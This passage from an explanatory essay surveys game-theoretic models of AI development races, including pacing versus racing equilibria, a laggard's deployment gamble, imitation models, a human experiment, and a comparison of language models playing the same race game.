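where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time when *m* = 5 and 99 percent of the time when *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

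Public information may show states that they are far apart, so they relax, or that they are close, so they cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the high-hostility example they plot, public information becomes more dangerous above *m* = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. When luck matters more than this, two states that know they are close gain little by cutting safety, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less, and a weak state remains willing to gamble.

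Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information thus depends partly on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when developers are improving an existing technology and know how resources turn into results, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. If so, openness could reduce the danger early in a technology's development and increase it later.

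The historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind. The United States then built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the idea that a state takes risks when it thinks it is weak. However, the risk in the model comes from skipping safety work on a new technology, which is a different danger from building more missiles.

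### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how firms divide limited funds between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total funds, the industry shifts towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

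They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm, yet the firms race for it anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose that winning is worth 100, every firm loses 200 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent whoever wins. A firm that builds the technology expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival builds it instead, the firm expects −80. A firm with no rivals would therefore not build the technology, but a firm that is sure a rival will build it prefers to build it first.

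*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a method from finance that values the option to invest now or later. Its "suicide region" is the set of conditions where competitive pressure makes firms invest and deploy as quickly as possible, even though they expect to lose by it. The paper calls racing the only rational strategy there. This holds for a firm that takes its rivals' speed as given, so it does not mean that nothing could stop the race. For example, in the two-developer game with damage of 100 and *p* = 0.4, each developer expects −10 if both go fast, and neither gains by becoming safe alone. But both staying safe is also an equilibrium, and it gives each of them 50.

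The Harris School article suggests that this reasoning helps to explain why heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while continuing to build it. This is plausible, but leaders might also behave this way if they thought the risk was small in their own hands but large in anyone else's.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to the article, they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because developers can afford more safety work alongside faster development. Above the critical size, however, more resources raise the risk of doom.

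### Why extra competitors help in one model and hurt in another

One of the same economists had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). Players in that model choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, player *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ^α divided by the sum of all players' *x*^α, where *x* is looseness and α measures how much being looser helps a player win. With two players, one who is 10 percent looser than the other wins 57 percent of the time if α = 3 and 95 percent if α = 30.

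In any equilibrium where players do not choose at random, all are equally loose. A stricter player could relax its rules to match the loosest without adding any risk, so it does. How loose they all become depends on the player who values winning most relative to the loss from a catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. A player with his view would assign zero value to winning but would still end up as loose as the others.

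Suppose that the keenest player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and that risk rises in proportion to looseness. If α = 3, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent with two players and 2.6 percent with ten. If α = 30, it is 42 percent and 21 percent. Having no restrictions at all is also always an equilibrium, so these figures assume that the players coordinate on the safest one.

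Two players are the worst case because a small advantage is then most likely to decide who wins. With ten players, the same advantage changes the odds much less, but the added risk to the player who creates it is the same, because dying in a catastrophe is equally bad however many others die. This result holds only if the player keenest to win does not value winning more than it fears catastrophe.

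In Armstrong and colleagues' model without information, by contrast, extra teams make each team more careless. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team suffers from its own low safety only if it wins. That happens half of the time with two teams and a tenth of the time with ten, while the gain from cutting safety does not shrink. In the exception in the table above, five teams are safer than two because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

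| Model | What determines the risk | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's level of safety | Usually more danger; less if teams know only their own capability and it matters a great deal |
| Polborn | The loosest restrictions that any player chooses | Less danger beyond two players |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The division of limited resources between speed and safety | More danger when the same total is split among more firms |

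Whether another AI company makes the world more dangerous therefore depends partly on whose system could cause a disaster. Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth if any company's system could, even one far behind the leader, while Armstrong and colleagues' is closer if only the first system to reach some level of power could. It also matters whether the new company brings its own staff and chips or takes them from existing companies, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on fragmentation holds total resources fixed.

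Emery-Xu and colleagues examine an intermediate case, in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety level and the loser's. Each state then bears only part of the effect of its own carelessness and relies on the other's safety work. When neither state knows its capability and hostility is at its highest, giving the two levels equal weight halves the safety level both states choose.

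Competition can also make developers too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. If arriving first is valuable, firms deploy too early, and this becomes more likely the more alike their technologies are. But a firm can also wait and learn from its rivals' experiments for free. If enough firms wait, fewer enter than would be best for the industry as a whole.

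## Modelling a race in which rivals watch and answer each other

In a one-shot game, a developer cannot catch up, give up, or punish a rival for speeding up. A model that runs over time allows all three, because each developer sees where the others stand and can change its plans. Each developer's best choice then depends on how its rivals would respond, so a threat can affect the race even if nobody carries it out. Game theorists count only credible threats, those a player would want to carry out when the time came. They call an equilibrium subgame-perfect if every threat in it is credible.

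### When a lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg and three other economists, shows how a tiny head start can decide a race. Two firms want the same patent, and a firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research costs but not both firms'. Suppose one firm starts a day earlier. If both carried on, it would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does, and the follower would then have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, even though it would have had a nearly even chance of winning the patent if both had continued.

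A firm that is behind stays in the race if it has some way of getting ahead. If the research has stages, for example, the firm may be lucky and finish the first stage before its rival, which may then quit instead.

A follower may also catch up before the leader notices. Suppose each firm takes zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's steps only afterwards. The patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two cost 20. The leader has one step to go and the follower two, and if they finish level, each wins half the time. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and draw level, but if the leader always took two, the follower would quit and the leader's second step would be wasted. In equilibrium, both therefore randomise. The leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time, the follower quits 76 percent of the time, and the follower wins about 5 percent of such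 races.

A follower that is two or more steps behind always quits. If firms saw each other's progress twice as often, half that lead would be enough to make the follower quit, and if they saw it without delay, any lead would end the race.

A competitor can be in the lead while further from the finish if it values the prize more. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two firms that take turns to move towards a finishing line. Suppose firm A values the prize enough to cover up to 10 units in one turn, and firm B enough to cover 6. If A is 9 units from the line and B is 7, B gives up even though it is closer, because finishing this turn would cost it more than the prize is worth, and if it stops short, A will finish. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), calls this A's "safety zone". If B were 5 units away instead, whichever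 firm moved first would win. Harris and Vickers find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

Luck keeps followers in the race, but they try less hard. Vickers calculated each firm's effort in a race of three stages, as a multiple of the value of the prize:

| Stages left: leader, follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
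| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |

In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. For a dangerous technology, this suggests that development is fastest when rivals are close together near the finish, and that everyone slows down when one has a clear lead. But the firms in this model slow down only to save money, and a firm that loses the race loses only what it spent. Adding the possibility of a disaster changes how each firm wants its rivals to behave.

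### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and may change it at any time. A firm's capability, *A*₁ or *A*₂, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold *X*, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. What matters for danger is how far the leader is above it:

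D = max(*A*₁, *A*₂) − *X*

If *D* is zero or less, there is no risk. If *D* is positive, a disaster arrives at a rate λ that stays the same or rises as *D* grows, and it ends both firms' profits for good. A pause does not remove the danger while the leader is still above the threshold. Before any disaster, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂)

and firm 2 likewise with the capabilities swapped. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. (These letters have new meanings here.) Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, and development itself costs nothing.

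"Racing" means going at speed 1, and "pacing" means moving along the threshold at speed *g*. In the simplest case, λ is the same at every positive *D*, and both firms start level on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β but may end at any moment, so each firm's expected profits, as a multiple of its current profit per period, are worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

If both pace, growth is slower but safe, and the value is

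1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more to both firms if the disaster rate λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth they give up by slowing down. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, that threshold is 2 percent per period.

### Why a shared preference is not enough

According to *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

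The model shows where the difficulty lies. Let α = 0.10, β = 0.06, *r* = 0.10 and λ = 0.03, so that both firms prefer pacing. If each had to commit to one speed for ever, these would be a firm's payoffs:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| Firm races | 16.7 | 11.1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms race and each gets 11.1. Each would prefer the 12.5 it would get if both paced, but pacing is not an equilibrium while either firm can get 16.7 by breaking away. Pacing becomes an equilibrium only if the rival sees the break and responds. If the rival starts racing at once, the firm that broke away gets 11.1 and would have done better to keep pacing.

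Racing also remains an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless gains no safety by holding back, because the rival will push the frontier past the threshold anyway. As in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Disaster rate λ | With the numbers above | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 2% | Only racing |
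| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 5% | Only pacing |

The upper cutoff comes from the case where a firm with a small lead is at the threshold and its rival is racing to catch up. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, it avoids the disaster rate λ for a while but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α in its own profits. The rival's path is the same either way, so β does not affect the cutoff. Once λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

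The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of risks over which the outcome depends on expectations.

If λ rises with *D*, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard" instead. This is the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising rate.

### The threat to resume racing

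One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to pace until either one races, and then to race forever. The threat of permanent racing is credible in the middle region because racing is itself an equilibrium there, which is also what makes the region dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh's main pacing strategy is less drastic. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. Once both are level at the threshold, they pace. Each firm looks only at the current positions, so neither has to remember who broke away.

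This strategy produces restraint only from some starting points. Two level firms that are already above the threshold have to pause while safety catches up, earning no extra profit and still exposed to disaster. In the example, at a disaster rate of 3 percent, they will wait at most 2.6 periods. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they race forever, although they would have paced had they started on the threshold. An agreement that would have held early on may therefore fail later, even if the firms and the risk per period are the same.

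Faster safety progress and a higher disaster rate both favour pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 2 and 5 percent to 0.8 and 2 percent, which moves a disaster rate of 3 percent from the middle region to the region where pacing is the only equilibrium. Patience also favours pacing, but only if the danger grows with *D*, because a patient firm cares more about the higher risks that come later in a race. However, if λ starts at zero and rises in proportion to *D*, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because firms that race then get ahead of safety so slowly that they face little danger for a long time.

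In judging how much risk is too much, the firms also count only their own lost profits. At a disaster rate of 1 percent per period they race, and the chance of disaster within 100 periods is about 63 percent. Cooperation between them is not always safe either. For some values in the middle region, firms that are patient enough can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

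### Hidden capabilities

An AI company's best internal models may be well ahead of the ones it sells. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals see a firm's internal models only after a deployment lag, *L*. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too.

In the numerical example, secret racing is worth 16.7 − 5.6e^(−0.06*L*). With no lag this is 11.1, the value of an open race, and it rises towards 16.7, the value of racing against a rival that never answers. It passes the 12.5 from pacing when *L* is about 4.8 periods. The same calculation for other disaster rates gives:

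| Disaster rate λ | Longest pause that level firms accept, with no lag | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 3% | 2.6 periods | 4.8 periods |
| 4% | 4.5 periods | 12.5 periods |
| 6% | 6.9 periods | Any |

Secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research, because this would shorten the lag.

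In Emery-Xu and colleagues' one-shot model, openness can make a race more dangerous, but rivals cannot respond to what they learn. In the model here they can respond, so they are less tempted to break away. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on whether rivals can act on what they see before the race ends.

### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and the danger comes only from further development. Suppose profits have the same form as before, and the disaster rate rises as the frontier advances. If the firms acted together, they would stop when the rate reached α − β, or 4 percent. In equilibrium they continue until it reaches α, or 10 percent, even if each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops at 4 percent cannot threaten to resume if its rival carries on. This is an argument for pauses that firms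 can lift if others break them, although an irreversible halt looks like the stronger commitment.

If firms learn of a stop too slowly, it is an equilibrium for them to keep racing until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they have moderate trust, stopping at once can also be an equilibrium, but a modest improvement in monitoring may destroy it, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Early stopping becomes possible again once detection is fast enough.

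### The laggard's gamble

Followers in a patent race quit when they fall too far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which a follower may instead deploy a technology before it is safe. In each period, each of two states has a fixed chance of reaching the next of three levels of knowledge about the technology. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Deployment is free of risk only at the top level. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which measures hostility and is below 1.

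In one example, a laggard is sure to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys now, it has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 29 percent chance of winning, and a 60 percent chance of doing neither and losing later. Let *e* be the harm to the laggard from losing, on a scale where winning is 0 and a disaster is 1. The expected harm is then *e* if it waits and 0.11 + 0.6*e* if it deploys, so it deploys if *e* is above 0.275.

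If this laggard caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful version that it understood better, with a disaster risk of perhaps 1 percent. So when hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, catching up reduces the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that catching up increases the danger when hostility is only moderate or the laggard is too weak to win, because the laggard would otherwise hold back. The leader may also deploy a riskier version to end the race before the laggard gambles.

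Followers in Vickers's model slow down because catching up takes effort and losing does them no further harm. A state that fears its rival's victory and already has something to deploy faces different incentives. Which model fits a follower depends on what it would lose by coming second and whether its present technology gives it a real chance of winning.

Safer technology can also increase the danger. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with *e* = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they can reach an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead. Research that cut the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent would make a disaster more likely overall. Larger safety improvements reduce the danger. Smaller ones are more likely to help when hostility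 is high, because the states were going to deploy anyway.

These results describe the safest equilibrium available, so real states could do worse. In the model, research advances at a fixed pace and costs nothing, so the states choose when to deploy but not how fast to develop.

### Moving although waiting is better

The "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes from comparing the first player to deploy with the one left behind. Suppose the winner takes everything. The technology is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and a disaster costs each player *K*. If π is the chance that the technology is safe, the two payoffs are:

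Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*K* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*K*

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better than following if *V* > *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be. But leading has a positive payoff only if *V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*K*)/π. The suicide region lies between these two values of *V*, and it widens as *K* grows.

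With π = 0.8, *I* = 8 and *K* = 400, the region runs from *V* = 10 to *V* = 110. At *V* = 60, the leader expects −40 and the follower −80, so each rushes to lead. In the model, safety improves only with waiting. If both waited until π reached 0.95, the leader would expect 29 and the follower −20, so even the follower would do better than the leader does now.

If a player also believes that its own technology is safer than its rival's, a larger potential disaster gives it a stronger reason to hurry. If it puts the chance of safety at 0.8 for its own technology and 0.7 for the rival's, it gains an extra 40 by deploying first, which is enough to make it deploy a technology with no commercial value. Both players may believe that their own technology is the safer one.

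The cancellation depends on the implicit assumption that the rival will deploy immediately if the player does not. Suppose instead that the rival deploys immediately with probability *q*, and that otherwise both wait until π is 0.95 and are equally likely to lead. Ignoring discounting, holding back is better than leading now if *q* is below about 0.53. If *K* doubles to 800, this threshold rises to about 0.72, so a larger disaster now deters deployment, contrary to the paper's main result. The suicide region describes players who are nearly certain that their rival is about to move, and it gives little basis for judging whether that certainty is justified.

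The number of rivals also matters, though the model has only two players. One rival with a 30 percent chance of deploying now would not make the player rush. With three such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one deploys now is 66 percent, and holding back is no longer the better choice.

### Safety that nobody chooses

None of these models lets players spend money on safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model and the preemption model, safety comes with time or knowledge, and Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If firms could pay to raise *g*, either firm's spending would benefit both. In the example where both pace, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases each firm's value from 12.5 to about 13.2 times its current profit per period. Each firm would pay up to 0.66 periods' profit for this increase, although the increase is worth twice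 that to the two firms together, and each would prefer the other to pay.

Some of these results extend beyond two players. Stafford and colleagues extend their model to three states and find that two leaders and one laggard can be the safest combination when hostility is moderate. With perfect monitoring, the upper limit on development in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more than two firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is. If real firms disagreed about where it was, each could believe that it was pacing while the other raced. Carrying out a threat to resume racing would then start the race that the threat was meant to prevent.

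## Imitation models and laboratory experiments on racing

In the race models described so far, developers work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. A modeller might drop this assumption because real decision makers often copy whoever seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory models such copying. It began in biology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that "evolution" can also mean changes in beliefs and norms, and that the theory's weaker assumptions about rationality often suit social systems better. *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* (1998) adds that even a perfect player has to allow for a rival's occasional mistakes, and that it is a small step from there to players with limited abilities.

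In a typical model, each developer in a population follows a simple rule, called its strategy. From time to time it compares its earnings with another developer's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the other developer earns and β is how strongly earnings influence copying. If the other earns 30 more, the probability is 57 percent when β = 0.01 and 95 percent when β = 0.1. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. If cutting corners pays, it can spread through the population without anyone planning it or working out an equilibrium.

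### Near and distant supremacy

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied this method to AI in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, appeared in 2020. Two developers compete for supremacy in some field, which takes *W* steps. A safe developer completes one step per round, and its precautions reduce its payoff by 1. An unsafe developer takes no precautions and completes 1.5 steps. Each round yields a benefit of 4, which the two share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of losing its winnings in a disaster, which falls to *p*/2 if it is unsafe half of the time.

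Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

Supremacy is near if *W* is small, say 100. The prize then outweighs everything else. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing early is valuable in itself. Ignoring the small round benefits, they are:

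| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 150(1 − *p*) | 75(1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 50 > 75(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.33. But safety spreads only if safe developers also do better in a mixed population. If half of the developers are unsafe, a safe one earns 25 on average and an unsafe one 112.5(1 − *p*), so *p* has to exceed 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, copying leaves all developers worse off than if they had all been safe. In a simulation with *p* = 0.75, 81 percent of developers ended up always unsafe.

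Conditional safety does not help in a near race. A conditionally safe developer loses half a step in the first round, can only match its rival after that, and so never catches up. With more than two developers, the dangerous range grows because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

If supremacy takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the benefits earned each round decide the outcome. Before allowing for disaster, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. A conditionally safe developer earns 0.6 against an unsafe rival only once and then matches it, so it loses almost nothing. When *p* is above 0.5, two conditionally safe developers also earn more than two unsafe ones. Matching a rival's behaviour can therefore sustain safety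 even when unsafe work is hard to detect. If detection is likely, it is better to be always safe.

This second result is weaker than the first. At *p* = 0.75, between 13 and 20 percent of developers in the distant simulations were always unsafe, whereas purely random copying among three strategies would give 33 percent. The payoffs differ so little per round that they hardly influence who copies whom.

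Han and colleagues also conclude that below *p* = 0.33 a regulator should let developers in a near race take the risk. This conclusion holds only because the model counts just the developers' own payoffs. Including harm to the public from a disaster would lower the threshold.

In practice, developers' behaviour depends on how close they believe supremacy to be, so announcing that it is near may move them into the more dangerous regime. *To Regulate or Not* similarly argues that the race itself can become real because people believe in it.

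Newer models add other groups to the population. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) includes users who can learn about developers' misconduct from the media. The resulting loss of reputation can make safety worthwhile for developers, but not if the reporting is unreliable or if safety or access to the media costs too much. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users differ in when they adopt a system and how often they check it, and weak enforcement allows unsafe strategies to persist. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how real scandals change developers' incentives as a question that is still open.

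### Whether people copy success

The copying rule has little experimental support. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, remark that there had been little or no evidence that people copy more successful opponents in repeated games. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, people on a grid played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. More than 70 percent of their moves matched the best-paid neighbour's, but with only two possible moves, many matches occur by chance. Simulated players who always copied the best-paid neighbour ended up with almost full cooperation or none, unlike the real players. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* found apparent imitation about 75 percent of the time, but defection was nearly always the best-paid move, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be copying success.

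Companies might still behave as the models assume. Investors and staff move towards firms that do well, so a profitable strategy can spread even if no manager imitates anyone. A modeller who relies on this mechanism should estimate how fast money and people move, since that speed replaces β.

### The experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race online. Of the 471 participants recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1.0 units of progress, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected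 length was nine rounds.

The round payoffs were the same as in the distant race above: 1 each if both players were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and 2.4 and 0.6 otherwise. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser always kept their round payoffs.

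| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves from round 2 on | Expected points each if both are always safe | Expected points each if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

People played unsafe more than half the time even when two unsafe players could expect to lose nearly everything. One reason is that a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who makes one unsafe move against someone who is always safe can expect about 103 points instead of 59.

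Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. It differed from the other two groups by a statistically significant amount in a simple comparison, but 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

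The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses. The clearest pattern in the data is that the odds of an unsafe move were more than twice as high after the rival had played unsafe. This effect is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance in a model that accounts for each pair's general level of unsafe play.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both participants had played safe, the odds of an unsafe move rose by about a third for each step a participant trailed. This effect is just significant if the analysis accounts for the participant's first move (p-value 0.048), but not otherwise (p-value 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimate is reversed, with those further ahead taking more risks. Unsafe moves also put a participant ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from a habit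 of taking risks.

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han used an imitation model with Han and colleagues' three strategies and a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when imitation depends strongly on earnings, the model predicts unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three levels of risk. Unsafe play drops sharply at 90 percent risk because staying half a step behind an unsafe rival is then safer than drawing level with it. People showed no such drop, and the model comes close to their behaviour only with much weaker imitation and more random choices. This fit is a weak test of the model, which has two adjustable numbers and only three medians to match. Each participant also played a single race against one rival, so the experiment could show people reciprocating each other's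 behaviour, but not a successful strategy spreading by imitation.

### Language models in the same game

In an August 2026 study, Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe moves in rounds 1–5 | Strongest predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
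| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option almost as often as people did, but it hardly responded to its rival. Claude Opus 5 chose it in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is close to the imitation model's predictions at those two levels and very different from how people played. Gemini-3-Flash's rate of unsafe choices fell from 100 percent to 72 and then 54 percent as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent.

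People also varied more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three patterns and nearly all of the two Claude models' records fell into two. Some of this difference comes from the design of the comparison, since 340 people with different habits played each other, while each model played only itself.

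Instructions that described a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the models' unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For people, measured attitudes to risk made no difference. A simulation that uses language models in place of executives may therefore mostly reproduce the personality that its designer wrote into the instructions.

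It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in detail only for an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its play also depended on the story around the game when P stood for a safe move and Q for an unsafe one, but not when the letters were swapped.

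Races with three, four and five players did not clearly support Han and colleagues' prediction that larger groups are less safe. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of group size.

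### From small stakes to companies and states

A participant who suffered a setback lost a few pounds at most, and nobody else was harmed. An AI company or a state risks far more and can harm other people. It also makes decisions through boards or ministries, and its staff can object. These differences could make real developers either more or less careful than the participants, so the 56 percent figure does not estimate how often companies cut corners. The rule that only winners suffer setbacks is also unrealistic, since a company that comes second can still have an accident.

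Every participant had a rival, so the experiment does not show that competition caused the risk-taking. Unsafe moves also paid more in each round, so people playing alone might have taken many of the same risks. A version without a rival would show how much of the unsafe play was due to racing.

Small games are more useful for testing a model's assumptions. If people who can see all the rules and all of their rival's moves barely respond when risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, a modeller should hesitate to assume that real developers will change their behaviour exactly where the equilibrium changes. The tendency to respond to a rival in kind is better supported than the rates, because it also appears in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it may work differently between organisations that take months to notice what a rival has done. Experimenters could test this by delaying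 when players see their rival's moves, and could include the hazard externality by letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings.

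## Modelling oversight that arrives late

Unlike developers in a race, who watch their rivals, supervisors have to watch the technology itself, whose effects may take years to appear. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the dilemma named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

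Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not foresee air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. By the time later generations could see the harm, the car was much harder to change.

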